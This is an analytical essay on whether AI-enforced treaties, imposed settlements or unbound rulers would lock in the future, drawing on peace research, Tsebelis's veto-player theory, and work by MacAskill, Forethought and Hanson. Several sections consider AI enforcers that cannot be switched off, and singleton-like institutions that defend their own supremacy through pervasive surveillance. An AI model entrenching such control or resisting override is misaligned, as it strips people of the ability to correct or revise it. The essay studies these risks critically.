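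Virginia Page Fortna's 2004 book *Peace Time* covers 48 ceasefires after the Second World War. She counted a peace as broken when the same two states fought another war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Decisive victories led to longer peace than draws, but the terms of the agreement mattered too. Peace lasted longer when the two sides had set up demilitarised zones, accepted peacekeepers or created joint commissions to settle disputes.

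In 2008 Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter extended the period studied back to 1914. They found that peace lasted substantially longer when the winner replaced the loser's government, and found less support for Fortna's claim that strong agreements help peace last.

Peace may last longer after imposed settlements even if imposing them has no effect. Winners can impose settlements mainly when they are much stronger, and a much weaker loser is unlikely to fight again whatever the settlement says. The table illustrates this with 200 invented wars. One in ten resumes if one side is much stronger, and half resume if the sides are evenly matched, regardless of the type of settlement.

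| | Imposed settlements that fail | Negotiated settlements that fail |
|---|---|---|
| **One side much stronger** | 9 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| **Evenly matched sides** | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
| **All wars** | 14 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

The totals are close to Licklider's figures, even though imposing a settlement has no effect in this example. Researchers studying wars between states controlled statistically for differences in military strength and other conditions, but nobody can measure everything that let one side dictate terms. Selection can also have the opposite effect and make strong agreements look less useful than they are, because enemies tend to adopt the strongest agreements when peace is hardest to keep, as Fortna found.

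These studies also measure whether fighting stopped, not whether the terms lasted, and parties can keep the peace while revising everything else. After 1945 the victors occupied Germany, divided it and replaced its government, and they never fought another war with the Germans. But the four occupying powers later agreed to reunification, and in 1991 they gave up their last formal rights over the country. Because the powers that imposed the settlement could change their minds, it remained open to revision even though it was one of the most thorough imposed settlements of the century.

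### Decline, death and catching up

Ikenberry's victors, the designers of the Baruch Plan and the founders of Intelsat all had reason to think their lead would shrink. If AI research speeds itself up, a leader might expect its advantage to grow. Forethought recognises that the United States would then be less willing to repeat the Intelsat bargain, in which it gave up later influence to get its way early. In the invented example of the postwar leader, a state that expected to stay dominant for all forty years would get 3,200 by dominating and 2,400 by accepting limits.

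Past promises also depended on people who died. Tsar Alexander died in 1825, and the understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill ended soon after Roosevelt's death. An AI enforcer could have held the United States to the Hyde Park memorandum regardless of what Congress wanted. But if Congress had instead given the enforcer the McMahon Act to uphold, the enforcer would still have been blocking cooperation in 1958, when both governments wanted to resume it.

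Countries that caught up with a dominant power could reopen a bad settlement. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly four years after Hiroshima, and building its own bombs helped Britain regain American cooperation. A country that falls behind in AI might never get that chance, so the terms it accepts at the start would matter much more.

Some allies would start with more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964 because, as Forethought points out, the United States relies on foreign technology for its lead in AI, as it did not for its lead in satellites. But AGI would have far greater military value than communications satellites did, so the United States would be more reluctant to share it. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement on a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

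Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat. It recommends avoiding major permanent decisions where possible and giving the project an effective monopoly on building AGI. If the project worked as intended, a member that disliked how the others ran it would have no rival project to join, whereas Intelsat's dissatisfied members and customers could eventually turn to other satellites and fibre-optic cables.

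## Which path leaves less room for later change

The country with the six-month lead could sign a treaty with its rival, restrict itself, impose rules on everyone else, or rule without making anything permanent. People who later thought it had chosen badly would face different obstacles on each path. The table compares the four paths as they would usually work once AI could enforce promises.

| | Mutual commitment | Self-binding | Imposed settlement | Unbound rule |
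|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can release it** | The parties together, or nobody if their enforcer ignores them | The leader, unless it has given that power away | The winner | There is nothing to release |
| **How many must agree to a change** | Every party | One, plus any outside guarantor | One | One |
| **What enforces it** | Retaliation, inspections or a joint AI enforcer | Deposits, automatic penalties or a machine the leader can't override | The winner's forces | The ruler's forces |
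| **How much of life it fixes** | Perhaps only shares and banned weapons | Usually one kind of conduct, such as attacking neighbours | Whatever the winner wants others to do | Nothing for good, but the ruler may regulate everything meanwhile |
| **Whether outside pressure survives** | Yes, while each party can still affect the other | Little, once the leader is dominant | Little | Little |

If we count the parties that have to agree to a change, a treaty looks like the most rigid path and unbound rule the most flexible. But a treaty leaves more room for change in other ways, because it may cover very little and each side still faces pressure from a rival it can't ignore. An enforcer that nobody could switch off would make the first three paths equally permanent in whatever it enforced.

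### How many parties must agree

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change an existing arrangement. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that large changes become impossible when there are many veto players, they want very different things, and each is internally united. Adding parties is enough by itself to make change less likely. If each party has an even chance of accepting a given change, independently of the others, a lone ruler makes the change half the time, two parties both accept it a quarter of the time, and five all accept it about 3 percent of the time.

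Real parties' opinions are seldom independent. Tsebelis showed in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) that an extra veto player makes no difference if its position lies between those of the others. Suppose China wants to limit new data centres to 10 a year and the United States wants a limit of 30. A European bloc that wants 20 will accept any change that both of them prefer, so adding it to the agreement doesn't make the limit harder to change. But a country that wants 50 could block a change they both prefer, such as lowering the limit from 40 to 30.

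"An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity", a chapter in Tsebelis's later book *Changing the Rules*, measures how much of a constitution is stuck in this way. Seven legislators hold positions 1 to 7 on a line, and each prefers provisions closer to their own position. If an amendment needs five votes, they cannot move any provision from 3 to 5. At 3, for example, only four members want to move the provision up and two want to move it down. Tsebelis works out the cases of five and six votes, and the same reasoning applies to other thresholds.

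| Votes needed to amend | Provisions that nobody can move |
|---|---|
| 1 (a ruler at position 4) | 4 only |
| 4 | 4 only |
| 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 |

Provisions can remain unchangeable even when most decision-makers have changed their minds. Tsebelis imagines that five of the seven legislators move to the right, three of them further than anyone had been before. With a five-vote rule, the legislature can now change only provisions that lie between the third member's old and new positions. With a six-vote rule it can change nothing, because the second member hasn't moved. Amending a treaty between rivals would normally require unanimity, so one government that kept its old views could block changes indefinitely.

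In 1987 the European Union's members agreed to decide many questions by a large majority instead of unanimously. According to Tsebelis, they then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. Changing the EU's treaties still required every government's agreement. König and Finke (2007) describe how 25 governments adopted a modest reform text that kept as much of the previous treaty as it changed. French and Dutch voters then rejected it.

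Studies of constitutions disagree about how much formal rules limit later change. In a 2015 study of 790 constitutions, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that amendment rules had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. They attributed the differences to political culture instead. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), Tsebelis replied that they had counted trivial amendments along with important ones, and had included dictatorships that could ignore their constitutions. In his own study of 94 democracies, countries with rigid constitutions made fewer significant amendments, while countries with flexible ones varied in how many they made. An easy procedure permits change without causing it, so a lone ruler who is free to change course might not do so.

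Both studies concern societies in which people die and others replace them, so a proposal that fails can later be put to different people. Suppose a proposal needs every party's consent and is made every twenty years, with each party having an even chance of accepting it each time. Two parties have a 76 percent chance of adopting it within five attempts, and five parties have a 15 percent chance. If AI ended ageing, as MacAskill expects it could, the same leaders might still be in power at the fifth attempt, with the same objections. Unanimity would then be a much greater obstacle than in any past treaty.

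### How much the rules cover

A treaty that is hard to amend does little harm if it covers very little. The United States and China could agree on who owns which resources and let each run its half as it liked. In a Forethought essay, Moorhouse suggests limiting early deals to ownership, with no terms about how the owners use their resources.

In a simple example, a society has a hundred important questions to settle, from property law to the treatment of digital minds, and someone proposes one change on each. A treaty between two powers covers five of the questions, so only a quarter of the proposals on those succeed. Each power decides the other 95 alone and accepts half the proposals, so each makes about 49 changes in total. A single ruler who also accepts half the proposals makes 50 changes if nothing has been made permanent, but only 20 if 60 of the questions have been put beyond revision.

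The two powers would also make different changes, so people could see which worked better. If the treaty allowed migration, they could move to the country they preferred. The loss of this choice is one of the main objections to world government in an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The essay's worst case is a global tyranny that nobody could escape.

However, a treaty that lets each party do as it likes at home also protects whatever it does there. MacAskill notes that a single country could use AGI to make its own constitution permanent, and that this would last as long as the country kept a stable share of world power. A treaty guaranteeing that share would remove the main threat to the constitution. The world might then contain two closed societies instead of one, with a border that neither could cross.

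The scope of the rules may also be hard to limit. Inspectors looking for hidden AI projects might need access to most research and much private communication. The winner could in principle impose a settlement as narrow as a treaty, for instance by banning only rival AI programmes, but it alone would decide where the rules stopped and could extend them whenever it wanted.

### Whether an unbound ruler keeps the future open

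A ruler who has made no commitments can reverse any ordinary decision the next day. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill doubts that a world dictator would use this freedom to hand back power or rethink what is right. People who seize sole control are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Even a well-meaning ruler has a reason to stay, because power helps protect what the ruler values. Stepping down could seem reckless, since a fascist or communist successor might undo it all. A ruler who didn't age would enjoy the benefits of office for much longer, and superintelligent advisers would explain how to keep them.

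Permanent rule could also arise without anyone planning it. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders find a way to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The leaders' chance of staying in power depends on how fast their terms grow. Suppose each term has a 95 percent chance of going as planned. Seven terms that begin at ten years and double each time last 1,270 years, and the leaders have a 70 percent chance of staying in power through all of them. If they had to secure each decade separately at the same odds, their chance of lasting 1,270 years would be less than 0.2 percent. If each term were twice as long as the last and half as risky, they would have about a 90 percent chance of staying in power forever.

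The rules could grow stricter in the same way. A government might begin by protecting only its hold on office and write permanent laws later. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring dangers, such as easily made biological weapons, that give leaders a good reason to build widespread surveillance, which would also help them stay in power. He therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and that it may already be possible to pass that point.

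A ruler that doesn't want to lock anything in could still do so through one bad decision, such as building an enforcer with no override or altering its own mind so that no argument could change it. If the chance of such a decision is 1 percent each year, the chance that the future is still open after a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. After three centuries it is about 5 percent. To keep the future open for long, the ruler has to reduce the yearly risk. At a tenth of a percent a year, the chance that the future is still open after a century would be about 90 percent.

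One way to reduce the risk is to require a second party's consent to anything irreversible. If two independent parties each had a 1 percent chance of wanting such a choice in any given year, both would want it in the same year only once in ten thousand years on average. The chance of going a century without an irreversible choice would then be 99 percent. Vetoes on irreversible decisions therefore keep change possible, even though vetoes on ordinary reforms make it harder, and an unbound ruler is subject to neither kind.

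### How rivals could freeze the future

Near-equal rivals don't automatically benefit from that second veto, because each can make irreversible choices within its own territory. If two powers each independently had a 1 percent yearly chance of closing off their own half of the future, after a century there would be a 13 percent chance that both halves were still open and a 60 percent chance that at least one was. With ten such powers, each in charge of a tenth, the chance that at least one part remained open would be 99 percent. The average share still open is 37 percent in every case, so division spreads the risk without reducing it. If the powers all relied on similar AI systems that made the same mistake, division might not even spread the risk.

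The survivors could try to persuade or pressure the others to reopen their societies, unless defence had become too strong. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill points out that such reversals would end at "technological maturity", when people had already made every important invention. If defence was much easier than attack at that point, existing borders could last indefinitely.

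The distances between stars might make an early division of resources especially hard to change in space. If each star system were easy to hold and very hard to conquer, the first division of the stars would shape every later one. Under a rule of first come, first served, the stars would go to whoever was strongest when settlement began, and under an auction they would go to whoever was richest. Owners might later trade some away, but they would start from that first division.

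Space could be divided up soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's energy output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore recommends putting restrictions on space settlement in place before it becomes practical. For example, new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Such a requirement might meet little resistance now, since governments mostly regard interstellar settlement as a remote possibility.

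A treaty enforcer could settle much more than permanent borders, which would fix who made decisions but not what they decided. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes two of a singleton's powers as preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain. An enforcer strong enough to stop both the United States and China from breaking a treaty would already have much of the first power. If it also had to inspect every laboratory, factory and police force for signs of cheating, it would be close to having the second.

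Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution with AGI and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. The institution would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or leaving for unsettled parts of space. Two rivals could therefore create a more permanent order than a dictator would, since a dictator might change their mind. This danger comes with the strongest kind of enforcement and would not arise from, for example, a treaty that relied on retaliation.

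Rivals who made no binding agreements would avoid this danger, but competition might then decide the future for them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future", in which the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory.

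Assadi identifies three things that could stop outside competitive pressure on a society: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. Each could also prevent later change. Outside pressure keeps a society changing, though people may have little control over the changes. But if technology stopped advancing, Assadi notes, the practices that happened to win under competition might remain dominant indefinitely.

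### Hanson's objections

In an Overcoming Bias post, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that fears of permanent lock-in rest on weak assumptions. He says that living forever doesn't give anyone stable values. Cities, clubs and nations outlive their members, and their values still change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, yet programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working well. He also argues that immortality wouldn't bring world domination, since many immortals could compete. Hanson thinks that only a very sudden takeover by one AI system could produce the lock-in MacAskill fears, and he considers that unlikely. Even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time, he adds, would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

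A world government might also decay. Hanson observes in *Will World Government Rot?* that the parts of large software systems and legal codes become so entangled that each change is harder than the last. People usually end up replacing big programs. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. In another Overcoming Bias post, he expects that a world government might promise more than it could deliver.

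These examples are strong evidence against permanent rule by institutions like today's, but weaker evidence against permanent rule by an institution run by AGI. Nations change partly because new people replace the old, and software decays partly because the machines and customers around it change. An AGI institution could restore its systems to an earlier state. Finnveden and colleagues note that a very cautious one could even stop philosophical or technological progress to avoid situations that might alter its values. Such a society would sacrifice a great deal to survive, and it might be helpless against a new danger. But it might also last a billion years before aliens disrupted it, and people who fear lock-in are worried about just this kind of society, which avoids decay by forbidding new ideas.

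Hanson later became more worried. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government run like today's governments probably wouldn't last long. He is more concerned about one that used futarchy, his proposal for letting betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. If its goal was to preserve itself and keep its residents happy, it might be quite good at preventing rivals from emerging while humanity slowly declined towards extinction.

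Hanson also objects to the remedy MacAskill proposed in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, that humanity should aim for a long period of reflection before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill wrote that governments might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and protect a variety of values from military competition. He called this the "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to manage all this could also impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such regulators than under competition. He also doubts that deliberation by experts has done much to change people's values.

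Entrenchment seems to be a serious problem for any treaty enforcer and for a governing coalition with no rivals. Hanson argues that as outside competition weakens, a government becomes freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, and one failure can affect the whole world. But the competition he prefers raises Assadi's worry that nobody would be choosing the outcome. A central body that could only veto a few irreversible acts would be less dangerous than one that supervised how values developed. Even a body with only this veto would need to find out who was preparing such an act, so its inspection powers could be the hardest to limit.

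### What happens at renewal

Vetoes protect whatever will happen if the parties fail to agree. Usually the existing rule continues, but a treaty can specify something else. Suppose again that five parties each have an even chance of accepting a proposal. They will change a permanent treaty about 3 percent of the time, but if the treaty ends unless all five renew it, it will survive only about 3 percent of the time. An expiry date can therefore make a very rigid treaty very fragile without changing who holds a veto.

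Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that to enforce one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". MacAskill quotes the letter in Forethought's essay on improving the future, and recommends that major new laws and institutions end unless people reauthorise them. He thinks this makes most sense where nobody yet knows what the right decision looks like, as with the rights of AI systems and the use of space. The term could be set in years or in computation. Computation might be the better measure if AI made a century of discoveries in five years, since a twenty-year law would then be out of date long before it expired.

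As with Moorhouse's twenty-year deals, expiry helps the weaker party only if it can still bargain. Suppose a treaty splits 100 units equally between two countries, but by the time it expires the stronger could get 80 without a treaty. The stronger country won't renew for less. The weaker country still has its veto, but using it would leave that country with only what it could get without a treaty. If the stronger country could take everything by then, expiry would release it from its promise to share.

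A review clause that keeps the old terms in force until everyone accepts new ones would prevent this, if someone could still enforce the old terms. It would also protect whoever benefited from a bad bargain. Intelsat's temporary terms included such a clause.

A middle option is to allow release by broad consent. If five of seven members could amend a treaty, no single member could hold the others to outdated terms or cancel the deal alone. Tsebelis's analysis suggests another way to loosen a treaty, by adding an alternative route to amendment, which never makes change harder. For example, a treaty might allow amendments either by unanimous agreement among governments or by referendums in most member countries. But with only two rivals, a majority requires both to agree, and in a larger group a dominant member could buy or coerce enough votes to get its way.

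Rules on amendment, enforcement and expiry can reverse the ranking that a count of vetoes alone would give. A narrow treaty that most members can amend, among powers that can still defend themselves, probably leaves more room for change than an unbound ruler whom nobody can stop from making an irreversible mistake. A permanent treaty with an enforcer that nobody can switch off leaves less room than either, at least on the subjects it covers. Expiry dates would do least for rules that a dominant power set alone, because that power would decide whether to let them expire.

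*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025) suggests using a series of short-term arrangements to reach a wise decision. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month without losing its lead, then extend the pause if its leaders needed longer to think. Once human-level AI was aligned, the country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution, which they might adopt for one year and then renegotiate. Each decision about how long to wait would draw on better information and better AI advice than people have today.

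A commenter objects that a world that commits itself first for a month and then for a year is also sliding gradually into lock-in. The commitments do lengthen in the same way as the rule of the leaders who turned ten years in power into twenty and then forty. But the commenter adds that those leaders want power throughout, whereas people who pause to deliberate may change their minds. A renewal keeps the future open only if the people deciding are actually able to refuse it. It is doubtful that they could if the leading country had grown much stronger during the year and the representatives depended on its AI for advice.

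### Fixing a procedure instead of values

Even a world that could revise almost everything would have to keep some things fixed, such as the rule that losers of elections leave office. Finnveden and colleagues think some kinds of stability may be crucial if liberal democracy is to survive in the long run. Their examples of goals that an AGI institution could preserve include that people should always revere a particular religion and that civilisation should always make its decisions democratically. An institution enforcing the first goal would have to obstruct people who had lost their faith, while one enforcing the second would carry out whatever the voters decided, including an end to official support for the religion.

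A fixed procedure can still produce a fixed result. If a majority may take away the minority's votes, one election can end meaningful elections. A government that designed its citizens to support it could hold free elections forever and win them all. MacAskill points out that this doesn't require a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them, and moral progress may work similarly. If people could choose the preferences of their children and their AI systems, each generation might pass on its own moral views with no room for doubt. The future would still be open by Ord's definition, because voters could choose differently, but locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because voters almost certainly wouldn't do so.

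A fair procedure therefore has to protect the sources of disagreement as well as count votes. It might guarantee free speech and the right to leave, limit the creation of loyal voters, and stop any one party from controlling the AI systems that advise everyone else. Each of these rules rests on a value that somebody might reject, so no procedure is completely neutral. But a constitution that fixes only such rules leaves far more for later generations to decide than one that also specifies a religion or an economic system.

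The rules for changing the procedure raise the same difficulty. If a bare majority can amend them, it can abolish them, and if nobody can, any mistake in them is permanent. The US Constitution of 1787 allowed amendments, but until 1808 it barred any amendment letting Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress banned it from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. Slavery itself remained legal until 1865, when Americans abolished it by amendment at the end of a civil war. MacAskill thinks the founders' liberal values could last for an extremely long time if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on them. An enforcer loyal to the amendment procedure would have carried out abolition, but one loyal to the founders' compromise over slavery would have blocked it.
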